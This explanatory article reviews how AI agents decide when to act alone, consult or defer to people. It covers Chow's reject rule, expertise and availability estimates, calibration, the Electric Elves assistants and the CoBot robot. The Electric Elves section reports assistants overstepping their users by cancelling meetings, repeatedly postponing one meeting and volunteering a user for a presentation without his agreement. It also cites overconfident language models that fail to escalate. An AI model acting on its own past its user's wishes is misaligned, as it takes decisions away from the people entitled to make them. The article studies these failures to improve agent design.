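# AI agents that learn whom to ask and when: modelling human expertise and availability

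## The decision to ask: what the agent must estimate

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as booking meetings, answering customers, changing code or paying bills. A person would make some of the decisions in these tasks better than the agent, and only a particular person is allowed to make some of them. An agent that can reach people therefore has to work out when to ask and whom to ask. Researchers have built systems for this since about 2000, first for office scheduling and later for robots, medical images, fraud alerts and language models. The basic mathematics is older and comes from machines that read printed characters.

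An agent that pays a company's invoices might receive one that lists new bank details for a long-standing supplier. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have written the invoice. The agent can decide on its own whether to pay or hold the payment. It can also consult, which means asking a person for information or advice, such as whether the supplier has changed banks, but making the decision itself. Or it can defer, which means handing the decision to a person. Escalating means stopping to consult or defer because of uncertainty, risk or missing authority.

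Much of the technical literature treats consulting a person and deferring to them as the same step. In learning to defer, engineers train a predictor together with a rule that sends some cases to people, and the system normally passes on the chosen expert's answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) separates the two steps, so that a system can get an expert's answer and then correct it. This matters whenever the agent has information that the person lacks. For example, a colleague might confirm that a supplier has changed banks without having seen that the new account is in another country. An agent that only consulted the colleague can still hold the payment, though it can also overrule a colleague who was right.

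### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read magnetic-ink numerals on cheques. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so the machine needed a way to reject them. Chow (1957) gave a weight to every outcome (a misreading, a rejection or a correct reading) and showed that the best machine calculates the expected loss of each available decision, including rejection, and chooses the one with the smallest expected loss. The weights could differ between mistakes, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine.

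His second paper on the subject, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), covers the simpler case in which all errors cost the same. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted the two together. If $W_e$, $W_r$ and $W_c$ are the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct reading, the machine should reject whenever its highest probability for any character falls below $1-t$, where

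$$t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}.$$

Rejected characters went to a second scan or to manual inspection.

The same reasoning fits the invoice. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's own choice is right, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong one and $c_l$ the cost of asking, with a right choice costing nothing. Acting alone then costs $(1-p)c_w$ on average. Asking an oracle, an idealised human who always answers and always correctly, costs $c_l$. So the agent should ask when

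$$(1-p)\,c_w > c_l, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost for a language-model agent, provided that the agent's estimate of $p$ is accurate. The threshold can be high. If an error costs 100 and a question costs 5, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 95% likely to be right. At 90% it should still ask, even though nine in ten of those questions will only confirm what it would have done anyway. Chow made the same observation about character-recognition systems. Rejection also discards some readings that would have been correct, so avoiding one error usually takes more than one rejection.

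On a yes-or-no question, an agent that picks the more likely answer will be wrong at most half the time on average. If asking is more than half as bad as a wrong answer, the agent should never ask.

### When the person can be wrong, or absent

Chow's cost of a rejection is one fixed number, whoever does the inspecting. Real colleagues differ in two ways that matter here. Expertise is the probability that a given person answers a given kind of question correctly, and availability is the probability that the person answers within the time allowed. Write $e_j$ and $a_j$ for the expertise and availability of person $j$. Suppose the agent adopts whatever answer arrives, pays $c_l$ only for an answered question, and falls back on its own judgement if nobody replies. The expected cost of asking $j$ is then

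$$a_j\,[\,c_l + (1-e_j)\,c_w\,] + (1-a_j)(1-p)\,c_w.$$

An error again costs 100 and an answered question costs 5. The agent alone is right 70% of the time, so its expected cost is 30. Ana, who buys from the supplier, is right 95% of the time but answers only 30% of requests. When she answers, the expected cost is 5 for the question plus 5 for possible errors; when she does not, it is still 30. The average is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24. Ben, in accounts, is right 85% of the time and answers 90% of requests. When he answers, the expected cost is 5 + 15 = 20, so the average is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21. The agent should therefore ask Ben, although Ana is right more often.

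Subtracting the formula from the cost of acting alone shows why. The saving from asking person $j$ is

$$a_j\,[\,(e_j - p)\,c_w - c_l\,].$$

The bracket is the value of an answer, 20 from Ana and 10 from Ben, and availability multiplies it. Ana would become the better choice if she answered more than 45% of requests. Because an unanswered request adds no cost here, a useful question is still worth asking when the person seldom answers. If every request incurred the 5, answered or not, the expected cost would be 27.5 with Ana and 21.5 with Ben, so asking Ana would barely reduce it. If only answered requests incur the 5, trying Ana first and then Ben would lower the expected cost to 17.7, provided that waiting added no cost. Waiting usually does add cost, and the designers of the Electric Elves office assistants had to account for this.

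The right person to ask also depends on $p$, the agent's own chance of being right, so the agent cannot rank its colleagues once and work down the list. Ben's answer is worth its cost only while $p$ is below 80%, and Ana's only while it is below 90%. Ben is the better choice up to 75% and Ana from there to 90%, above which the agent should ask nobody. When $p is low, almost any answer improves on the agent's own, so the chance of getting a reply matters most. When $p$ is fairly high, only someone who knows considerably more than the agent can help. Raising the cost of a question has a similar effect. At $p$ = 70%, Ana becomes the better choice once an answered question costs more than 10.

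*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these factors in one framework for choosing among human and AI helpers. Bhatt and colleagues say that most work on routing between a person and an AI system assumes everyone is always available. They instead use a yes-or-no filter, in which the system knows which helpers are free at each step and considers only those. This works for a duty roster but not for Ana, who may or may not reply.

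Their treatment of cost is more doubtful. They score a helper by multiplying the chance of a right answer on the present case by the helper's long-run accuracy, then dividing by the helper's price. If there is only one kind of question, those two probabilities are equal, so a helper who is right 95% of the time at a price of 5 scores 0.18, and one who is right 60% of the time at a price of 1 scores 0.36. The score leaves out the cost of an error, so the second helper ranks higher however large that cost is. But if an error costs 100, the expected total cost is 10 with the first helper and 41 with the second, which makes the second a much worse choice. This is why it makes sense to count a person's time and an agent's mistakes in the same units and add them up.

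### Calibration

These calculations all depend on $p$, which the agent has to estimate. Its estimates are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% turn out right. Checking calibration requires a record of past decisions and their outcomes. The table gives an invented record, with the loss from an error again set at 100.

| Stated chance of being right | Decisions | Right | Error cost per decision, from the stated chance | Error cost per decision, from the record |
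|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 69 | 30 | 31 |
| 80% | 100 | 81 | 20 | 19 |
| 95% | 100 | 70 | 5 | 30 |

The agent's estimate is close enough in the first two rows. In the last row, it puts the expected cost of acting at 5, no more than the cost of a question, so it does not ask even an oracle. Its errors over the hundred decisions cost 3,000, whereas asking an oracle would have cost 500. The agent sees even less reason to ask real colleagues, because the 95% it assumes for itself equals Ana's expertise and exceeds Ben's, which makes their answers look worthless. Asking Ben would have reduced the total to about 2,100.

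DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju state as a theorem that if an agent overstates its chance of being right by a constant amount, its effective threshold for acting alone drops by that amount. With a threshold of 95% and an overstatement of 25 points, the agent asks only when its real chance of being right is below 70%. An agent that understates its chance interrupts people over decisions it could have made alone. The language models they tested were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

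Chow showed that the error rate of an optimal reader can be calculated from how often it rejects at each threshold, without counting the errors. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972) tried this with probabilities estimated from samples and found that the calculated error rate was too low. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The invoice agent might therefore need a stricter threshold for changed bank details than for routine bills, if its record shows that it is overconfident about those changes. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that these probabilities are still hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks.

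This requirement can be relaxed a little, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule needs only the side of the threshold on which the probability lies. If a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 80%, and the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. Small estimation errors therefore matter only near the threshold. With several people to choose from, there are more thresholds (75% and 90% for Ben and Ana), so there are more places where a small error can change the agent's decision.

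The agent's estimates must also separate easy cases from hard ones, because calibration alone can be useless. An agent that is right on 70% of invoices and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but it will send them all to Ben, at an average cost of 21. Suppose the agent is right on 90% of ordinary invoices and 50% of odd ones, the two kinds are equally common, and Ben does equally well on both. If the agent could tell them apart, it would handle the ordinary invoices alone and send Ben the rest, which would lower the average cost to 16.5.

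### Facts, wishes and authority

So far, a "right" decision has had only one meaning. With the invoice, at least three things may be unclear, and the agent would need to ask different people about them.

Whom the agent should ask depends on whether its question is about fact, preference or authority. Whether the supplier changed its bank account is a question of fact, so the agent should ask whoever is most likely to know. That is probably Ana, or the supplier's accounts department, reached on a phone number that did not come from the invoice. Whether the company would rather pay late and safely or pay promptly and keep the supplier's goodwill is a question of preference, so the agent should ask the people whose preferences count. A fraud specialist with twenty years' experience could only guess at them. Who may approve a payment to an unverified account is a question of authority. The company's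 rules name that person, who may well know less about the supplier than Ana does.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the right answer as the human's own preference, so in their model the person to whom the agent escalates cannot be wrong. That assumption is reasonable when a viewer chooses between two films, but it is much stronger when a hotel manager predicts whether a guest will cancel, which is one of their test tasks.

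Authority limits who may decide, and it does not enter the expected-cost calculation as a probability. An agent that is 99% sure a payment is correct has no more permission to make it than one that is 60% sure. Bhatt and colleagues handle permission with the same filter as availability, so a helper without the necessary security clearance drops out before any comparison of costs. As an illustration, they express the European Union's AI Act as a rule that only humans may take high-risk cases, a version they themselves call simplistic. It is still sensible to apply authority first and then use expected cost to choose among those who remain. One invoice can require two people, with the agent consulting Ana about the bank account and deferring to the finance director on the payment. Ana's confident "yes, they moved" is evidence about the account, and the agent should not treat it as approval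 of the payment.

### Four estimates to look for

The decision to ask depends on four estimates: the agent's own chance of error, each person's expertise, each person's availability, and the downsides of errors, questions and delay. It helps to know whether the system learned each estimate or its designers set it.

The agent's own error is the easiest estimate to check when outcomes become known, as when the supplier complains or the money disappears. When outcomes stay unknown, no one can compile a record like the table above, and no evidence supports the agent's stated confidence.

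Expertise takes longer to estimate because it varies with the kind of question. Bhatt and colleagues divide questions into kinds and count each helper's right and wrong answers within each, starting from a prior guess. If that guess counts as one right and one wrong answer, nine right out of ten gives Ana an estimate of 10/12, or 83%, while a newcomer with a single right answer gets 67%. The weakness of this method is that the counts grow only for people the agent asks. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* states formally that the losses unqueried experts would have incurred generally stay unknown. An agent that settles on Ben early may never find out that Ana would now do better.

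People's skills and availability also change over time. In one experiment in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), a simulated expert gradually shifts from being good at the first two of four classes to being good at the other two. Two other experts shift in their own ways, and all three are available only some of the time. A single average accuracy for each expert would miss such a shift, and counts from before the shift would mislead the agent for some time afterwards.

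Availability is simple to count, since every request either gets an answer in time or does not, but a count from quiet weeks is a poor guide to availability at the end of the financial year. The costs are usually the least examined of the four. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat them as known and fixed, and list this as a limitation of their study. In the invoice example, a designer who set the cost of an answered question at 5 when it really cost Ana or Ben 12 would have sent the agent to the wrong person.

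## Electric Elves: office assistants that passed decisions to busy people

From June to December 2000, ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute let software assistants manage much of their office routine. The group called each assistant Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, and the whole system Electric Elves. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the assistants decided when to involve their users, who included all three authors.

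Friday moved meetings when its user was running late, bid for speaking slots on the user's behalf and ordered lunch. It reached people through a dialog box on their office computer, a Palm VII handheld or a mobile phone. Its hardest and most frequent decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew, while Friday had to infer it from clues such as the user's location. But if Friday asked and got no reply, the other attendees were left waiting in the meeting room, an example of the cost of delay, meaning what is lost while the agent waits for an answer.

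### Two decision trees and a time-out

The first version of Friday learned from examples. Whenever it had a decision to make, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard program called C4.5 turned these answers into two decision trees, which are nested if-then rules. One predicted what the user would want done, and the other whether the user would want Friday to do it without asking.

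Early tests were promising. But when Friday used the second tree and the result was to defer, it waited indefinitely for the user to reply, while the user's colleagues wasted their time in the meeting room. The designers added a time-out, so that Friday acted on its own prediction if the user didn't reply within five minutes. This helped, but once the system was running continuously, Scerri and colleagues recorded four serious failures.

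Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples, as any learning system sometimes will. The deeper problem was that neither tree represented how much worse it is to cancel on the director than to cancel a chat with a colleague. Unlike Chow's rule, the trees imitated the user's past answers and did not weigh the chance of an error against the harm it would do.

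Pynadath's assistant, Friday, cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when he did not reply within five minutes. Friday was right to defer to him, but it then made the decision with no more information than before. A short postponement would have disrupted the group much less than a wrong cancellation and given Pynadath more time to reply.

A third Friday agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but its decision trees handled each decision separately. They didn't account for the accumulated nuisance to the other participants, so the agent could not work out that a single longer delay would be better.

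Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, because it had learned from too few examples and again timed out waiting for his reply. Only Tambe could have answered, since the question was about his own preference. Users took about two days on average to decide whether to present. If replies arrive at a constant rate with that average delay, the chance of getting one within the five-minute time-out is about 0.2%, which made asking almost pointless.

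### Planning for silence

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single hand-over with a planned sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has up to five minutes to decide before the agent takes the decision back. A alone means that the agent decides immediately, and H alone means that it asks the human and waits indefinitely. D stands for a change of plan that gives the human more time, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. HDHA therefore means that the agent asks, postpones, leaves the decision with the human a while longer, and finally acts alone.

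To compare strategies, they calculate the expected utility of each:

$$EU = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,[\,Q(t) - W(t)\,]\,dt.$$

$P(t)$ is the response-time distribution, the probability density of getting a decision at time $t$ from whoever has control at that moment. $Q(t)$ is the expected quality of that decision, which combines the chance that it is right with the loss if it is wrong. Quality can change over time, since people can judge better whether they will make a meeting when it is about to start. $W(t)$ is the wait cost, the total loss to the team by time $t$ from not having a decision. The bracket is the value of a decision that arrives at time $t$, and the integral averages this value over all the times a decision might arrive.

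For a strategy that asks the human and takes the decision back at time $T$, the integral splits into two parts:

$$\int_0^T P_H(t)\,[\,Q_H(t)-W(t)\,]\,dt \;+\; \Big(1-\int_0^T P_H(t)\,dt\Big)[\,Q_A(T)-W(T)\,].$$

The first part covers replies that arrive in time. The second part is the probability of silence multiplied by the value of the agent's own decision at time $T$, less the harm the wait has done to the team. The integral inside the large brackets is the person's availability. It depends partly on the agent, because the agent chooses how long to wait.

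Postponing a meeting carries a fixed penalty, but it also returns the penalty for waiting to an earlier, lower level. If Friday delays a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the next few minutes without a decision carry only the penalty they would have carried 15 minutes before the original start time. Postponing is most useful when the user is moderately likely to reply, because a user who answers quickly does not need the extra time and one who hardly ever answers will not use it.

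The same model gives the best time-out. Scerri and colleagues' worked version assumes that the quality of each decision-maker stays constant and that a user who has not yet replied is always equally likely to reply in the next minute. If the mean response time is $m$, differentiating the expression above with respect to $T$ shows that the agent should keep waiting as long as

$$\frac{Q_H - Q_A}{m} > W'(T),$$

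where $W'(T)$ is the cost of one more minute's wait. The left side is what the agent can expect to gain from that minute.

Suppose that the user's decision is worth 30 more than Friday's, and that after $t$ minutes further waiting loses $0.5t$ of value per minute. Scerri and colleagues put the mean response time at five minutes for a dialog box on the office computer and an hour for the Palm. Friday should wait 12 minutes for a reply from the computer but only one minute for a reply from the Palm. A fixed five-minute limit would be too short for the computer, where 63% of replies would arrive in time, and too long for the Palm, where only 8% would.

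If each minute of waiting does the same harm, the inequality holds either at every moment or at none, so the agent should either ask and wait indefinitely or not ask at all. Taking a decision back makes sense when each further minute does more harm, as it does once people have gathered in a room.

Assuming a constant chance of reply is convenient but questionable, because silence is evidence that the person is away. If Friday cannot tell whether a user is at the computer or out with the Palm, and both are equally likely, ten minutes without a reply reduce the probability that the user is at the computer from 50% to 14%. The agent should then give up sooner than the average response time suggests. Friday partly avoided this problem by tracking its user's location.

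### Ana and Ben when silence has a cost

The invoice example shows how much the order in which the agent should ask people depends on the penalty for delay. Ana knows more than Ben but replies far less often. The table uses the earlier figures for both, with a penalty added for each unanswered request, and the agent decides alone if nobody replies.

| Strategy | Silence costs 0 | Silence costs 6 | Silence costs 10 |
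|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Ask Ana | 24 | 28.2 | 31 |
| Ask Ben | 21 | 21.6 | 22 |
| Ask Ana, then Ben | 17.7 | 22.3 | 25.4 |
| Ask Ben, then Ana | 20.4 | 21.4 | 22.1 |

Everyone's expertise and availability are the same in every column, but the best strategy changes with the penalty for silence. With no penalty, the agent should try Ana first and then Ben, as before. With a penalty from about 4.5 to 8.6, it should ask Ben first and keep Ana as a backup. With a penalty of 10, it should ask only Ben (22), and asking only Ana would be worse than asking nobody.

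Scerri and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, whose quality and response times they set at random. When delay did very little harm, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the most capable decision-maker and leave it there. When delay was very harmful, the agent usually did best to give that decision-maker a brief chance and then act itself. Longer sequences of transfers were best mainly when delay did moderate harm. The best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases.

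### Friday in daily use

The designers implemented strategies using a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next and the reward for each outcome. Friday's model of a single meeting had 2,800 situations, defined by details such as the time, the user's location, any reply and the number of earlier postponements. A standard algorithm found the best action for each situation. Friday could ask, wait, postpone the meeting, or announce that the user would or would not attend. For example, it might ask, wait when no reply came, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user was still somewhere else.

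The designers estimated the response times and chose the weights for a late start, a postponement and a missed meeting. Friday calculated its own chance of error from the user's location and a model of the user's movements. For expertise, the designers assumed that any answer from the user was correct, so the model did not allow for users who might mislead Friday by optimistically promising to arrive in 15 minutes.

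Over seven months, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed or cancelled, and their assistants usually made at least half of the delays without asking. The assistants also ran auctions for speaking slots, each bidding on its user's behalf. Software chose the speaker in five of seven auctions. One of those winning bids listed the user as willing but not capable, which Scerri and colleagues present as a sign of the system's flexibility.

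Their main evidence that the new design worked is that none of the four failures happened again. This is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after comparison within one small group, without a control group. One of the failures could not have recurred, because the designers gave a fourth postponement of the same meeting an infinite penalty. The counts of meetings and delays show that people used the system, but nobody checked each autonomous decision against what the user would have wanted. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that subjective feedback makes it difficult to say whether the decisions were optimal. We therefore can't tell from the deployment how often Friday was wrong, whether its probabilities were calibrated, or whether a simpler rule with better penalties would have done as well.

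For the speaker auctions, a simpler rule did as well. The costs and the pattern of bids hardly changed from one auction to the next, so the designers could replace the decision process with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then chose. When they replayed logs from three past auctions, the code closed the bidding within a few hours of when the original process did.

Some users also adapted to Friday by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case it decided they were late and postponed the meeting. This may have saved their colleagues time, but it also means the punctuality record partly reflects users' efforts to prevent postponements. Others felt they had less privacy because the system posted their location on a web page. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), in *Electric Elves*, later listed privacy and office social norms among the project's main lessons,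 along with the question of when to hand over control. A separate version for travellers was used at DARPA, the American defence research agency, but Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) report in *Beyond the Elves* that its deployment did not go exactly as planned.

The model also treated each decision in isolation. A person asked ten questions will answer more slowly than a person asked one, and two assistants may both interrupt their users about a meeting that a third assistant is about to postpone. Scerri and colleagues left these interactions between decisions to future work, along with letting Friday consult a user without handing over the whole decision.

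### When Friday asked most

Scerri and colleagues then varied the penalties in the model and counted the situations in which Friday's best action was to ask. As the penalty for changing plans rose, this number went up and then down, so Friday was least autonomous when the penalty was moderate. Friday can decide alone when the penalty is tiny, because a mistaken postponement does little harm, and when it is extremely large, because postponing is almost never right. The user's judgement is most valuable in between, where either choice could be a serious mistake.

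The penalty for keeping colleagues waiting had a similar effect, but for a different reason. When it was low, errors about the user's arrival did little damage, so Friday had little reason to ask. When it was very high, waiting for a reply did too much harm, so Friday acted alone even though its judgement was poor. In Chow's rule, a higher penalty for errors always gives the machine more reason to ask. For Friday, a higher penalty for keeping colleagues waiting makes both errors and delays worse, so it can lead the agent to ask less.

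These counts describe the policy, but they give rare situations the same weight as common ones, so they don't measure how often the agent would interrupt users in an ordinary week. They do show where the designers' guesses matter. Small changes around the settings in use made little difference, but elsewhere a slight change in the value assigned to a meeting without the user altered the policy sharply.

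Users could also overrule the calculation by forbidding or requiring particular situations and actions through a simple form. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and others forbade it to act alone in certain circumstances. The algorithm first excluded any action that had some chance of leading to a forbidden situation, then satisfied as many requirements as it could, and finally maximised expected utility among the remaining actions.

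These rules can bring back the indefinite wait if, for example, a user forbids Friday to act alone at the start of a meeting, wrongly expecting always to be at the computer to answer. The rules from all users combined included only ten different ones, which together removed 1,180 of 2,760 situations and still left a very large number of possible strategies.

### The cost of an interruption

Friday set a higher penalty for asking a user by mobile phone than by dialog box, but the penalty did not depend on whether the user was writing a grant proposal or reading the news. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999), from Microsoft Research, had already proposed a way to estimate how the penalty for interrupting a user with an email alert depends on what the user is doing.

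Their system calculated the probability of each state the user might be in, such as concentrated writing, browsing or a meeting. It drew on the calendar, the time of day, sound in the room and activity on the computer. Each state had its own cost of interruption. On the other side of the calculation was the cost of leaving the message unread until the user next checked email without a prompt. In simplified form, the net value of an alert is

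$$r\tau - \sum_j p_j c_j,$$

where $r$ is the expected loss per minute of delay, $\tau$ is the expected time until the user would look anyway, $p_j$ is the probability that the user is in state $j$, and $c_j$ is the cost of interrupting that state. The system should send the alert if the result is positive.

Suppose that a message loses 2 units of value per minute and that the user will probably check email in 15 minutes. An alert now would save 30 units. Interrupting the user does 40 units of harm if they are concentrating and 5 if they are browsing. If there is a 60% chance that they are concentrating and a 40% chance that they are browsing, the expected harm is 26 units, so the alert is worthwhile. If the user would check in 10 minutes, the alert would save only 20 units, and the system should wait. An agent with a question faces the same choice, because a person who will soon be free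 may not need interrupting now.

Horvitz and colleagues also considered grouping several messages into one alert. This provides the combined value of the messages while interrupting the user only once, though a longer alert takes more attention. They warned that adding the messages' values can overstate the benefit when several concern the same thing.

This approach requires a good estimate of how busy someone is. Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues (2005) tested how well simple sensors could provide one in *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*. They recorded 602 hours of video and sound in the offices of four university administrators, and asked them at random moments to rate their interruptibility from 1 to 5. The administrators were present for 672 of these requests and answered "highly non-interruptible" to 32% of them, so a system that never predicted that rating would be right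 68% of the time.

The best model distinguished "highly non-interruptible" moments from all others with 82.4% accuracy. Forty people who watched short clips of the same offices were 76.9% accurate, on a slightly smaller set of moments where the baseline was 70.6%. The observers tended to rate the administrators as more interruptible than the administrators rated themselves. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that people may have this bias when they want to interrupt someone.

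The most useful clue by far was whether anyone in the office was talking, which gave 75.9% accuracy by itself. Adding telephone use, keyboard and mouse activity, and the time of day raised accuracy to 79.2%. These figures came from simulated sensors, with people watching the recordings and noting what a sensor would have detected. When the researchers replaced the hand-coded talk signal with a crude sound detector, accuracy was 76.9%, the same as the human observers'.

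The 82.4% accuracy is probably somewhat optimistic, since the researchers appear to have chosen the model's ten features using the same data they used to measure its accuracy. The four administrators also had similar jobs and almost always left their doors open. The test never excluded all of one person's data from training, so it did not measure how well the model would work for someone new. Fogarty, Hudson and Lai (2004) had meanwhile built working sensors and tried them in the offices of ten workers with more varied jobs, and their results supported the original findings.

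Interruptibility and availability are different but related. In 54 of the 672 cases, the administrator heard the request but did not answer within 30 seconds, usually because of a phone call or a visitor. The researchers counted these cases as "highly non-interruptible". An agent that asks a question at such a moment disrupts the person more than usual and is less likely to get an answer.

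## CoBot: a robot that learned which office occupants could help

Friday asked questions only of its own user. A robot lost in an office building can ask anyone nearby, but some people are much more likely to answer than others. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University faced this problem with CoBot, a wheeled robot that carried objects, delivered messages and escorted visitors around their building. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2015) report in *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* that CoBot travelled more than 8.7 km in two weeks of daily runs.

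CoBot has no arms, so somebody always has to press the lift buttons for it. It also asks people where it is when crowds or imprecise sensors leave it unsure, and this need is harder to predict. The person supplies only the location, and CoBot still chooses the route itself rather than deferring to them.

### When being lost matters

The researchers first had to decide how uncertain CoBot should be about its position before it asked for help. The robot tracked its position as a set of weighted guesses. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes one set of trials that used two signs of uncertainty. Either the guesses were widely scattered, with a standard deviation above two metres, or they implied different next moves, some a turn and others going straight on.

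The researchers sent CoBot through the same schedule of twelve meetings, about 818 metres in all, with different rules for asking. When it asked at either sign of trouble, it asked 62 questions and took 2,015 seconds. When it asked only if both signs were present, it asked eight and took 1,653 seconds, slightly less than the 1,692 it needed without asking anyone. That 39-second gain is too small to rely on, since they give no measure of variation between runs. The drop from 62 questions to eight is much more convincing. With the stricter rule, CoBot asked nothing in the corridors, where an error of a few metres seldom changes what it should do next and an answer would therefore rarely have been useful.

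### People as a source of observations

In those trials, a visitor walked beside CoBot, so it always had someone to ask. In *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) considered a robot that travels alone and has to find its helpers in their offices.

They used a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In Friday's model, an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent is assumed to know which situation it is in. In a POMDP, the agent receives only observations, such as sensor readings, that are more likely in some situations than in others. It uses them to maintain a belief, which is a probability for each situation it might be in, and chooses its actions based on that belief. One of these actions is asking a question, which can make the belief more precise through the answer but does not move the robot.

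In Rosenthal and colleagues' version, each person has four properties: a fixed location, an availability, an accuracy (the same thing as expertise) and a cost of asking. The robot can question a person only at that person's office. If person $j$ has availability $a_j$ and expertise $e_j$, the robot gets the right location with probability $a_je_j$, a wrong one with probability $a_j(1-e_j)$, and no reply with probability $1-a_j$. For someone who answers 70% of the time and is right in 90% of those answers, these probabilities are 63%, 7% and 30%.

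Reading a noisy sensor several times averages out its errors. Rosenthal and colleagues assume that asking a person again does not help in the same way, since someone who is out will still be out a moment later. After one unanswered question, the robot takes the best action that does not involve asking.

### Learning who answers

Nobody knows these probabilities when a robot arrives in a new building, so Rosenthal and colleagues had the robot learn them as it worked. Before each action, it either follows its current best plan (exploiting) or acts at random (exploring). Exploring lets it learn about people it would never ask under its current plan.

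After a question, the robot has to decide whose record to update, which is awkward when it doesn't know whose office it is at. It divides the evidence according to its belief. If $b(s)$ is the probability that it is at location $s$ and $t$ is the number of the current run, the estimated availability there becomes

$$\hat a_s \leftarrow \Big(1-\frac{b(s)}{t}\Big)\hat a_s + \frac{b(s)}{t}\,y,$$

where $y$ is 1 for an answer and 0 for silence. Suppose that on the tenth run the robot is 80% sure it is outside one office and gives the office next door the other 20%, with both availabilities estimated at 50%. Silence lowers the first estimate to 46% and the second to 49%. An answer would raise them to 54% and 51%.

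This can blame the wrong person, as Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a robot might visit two neighbours equally often, one who always answers and one who never does. Each time, it is 75% sure which door it has reached, and it is right 75% of the time. If it divides credit and blame by that belief alone, its estimates of how often they answer will settle at about 63% and 38% instead of 100% and 0%. An accurate answer helps because the robot also learns from it whose door it is at.

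The estimates of expertise have a more serious problem, which is that the robot judges people's answers by the same belief that was too uncertain to act on. When it hears "you are at office B", it raises its estimate for B's occupant in proportion to its belief that it is at B, and lowers its estimates for the others in the same way. If it was 60% sure that it was at office A, a correct answer from B's occupant lowers the estimate for A's occupant the most, even though that person said nothing. The robot can sometimes find out later whether an answer was right. For example, Veloso and colleagues describe how, when a passenger tells CoBot too early that the lift has reached its floor, the robot drives out, recognises that it is on the wrong floor and plans again. Counting such cases would measure expertise directly.

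Recomputing the whole plan after every question would take too long, so the robot does it only when a chi-squared test shows a significant change. The test compares the answers and silences received with the numbers that the current plan predicts. If $n$ questions have brought $k$ answers and the plan assumes availability $a$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(k-na)^2}{na}+\frac{\big((n-k)-n(1-a)\big)^2}{n(1-a)},$$

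and the robot replans if this exceeds 3.84, the usual limit for 95% confidence. With an assumed availability of 70%, fifty questions should bring 35 answers. Thirty answers give a statistic of 2.4 and the old plan stands, while 28 give 4.7 and the robot replans.

Repeating the test after each question produces more false alarms than the nominal 5%, though a false alarm wastes only some computation. The test can also detect a statistically significant change that doesn't affect whom the robot should ask, or miss a smaller change that makes another person the better choice.

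The method required far less replanning than earlier ones. In simulation, the robot recomputed its plan 20 to 30 times while learning availability, and 30 to 40 times while learning expertise as well. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, earlier methods recomputed the plan between a thousand and a million times on problems of similar size. Those methods also needed an oracle to tell the robot its true location.

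### The price of exploration

The simulation used a benchmark with five states. The robot starts in one state and heads for either of two offices, but it ends up at the other office a quarter of the time and cannot tell which it has reached. It then turns one of two ways. The correct turn depends on the office and brings a reward of 10, while the wrong turn brings a penalty of 10. Before turning, the robot can ask the occupant where it is, with a penalty of 1 if the occupant answers and none otherwise.

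One occupant answered 70% of the time and the other 40%. In a test where all answers were right, the robot began by assuming that neither would ever reply, and after 5,000 runs it estimated their availabilities at 67% and 41%. Rosenthal and colleagues say that the estimates settled within 1,000 to 2,000 runs. They also compared the average reward from different ways of learning over 10,000 runs:

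| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Explore only | −0.215 |
| Rosenthal and colleagues' method | 3.021 |
| Exploit only | 4.742 |
| Best plan, true values known | 5.577 |

On average, the exploit-only robot earned over 50% more reward than the robot that used Rosenthal and colleagues' method. They still prefer their method, because the exploit-only robot earned very little when it first chose the route with lower availability, and a lot otherwise. Consistency can be a good reason, since a building with one robot gets only one of these outcomes. But they don't report the spread of results or the reward in the bad cases, so readers can't tell how much their method reduces the risk of a low reward. Their introduction and conclusion also claim that the method earns more than both alternatives, which their results contradict.

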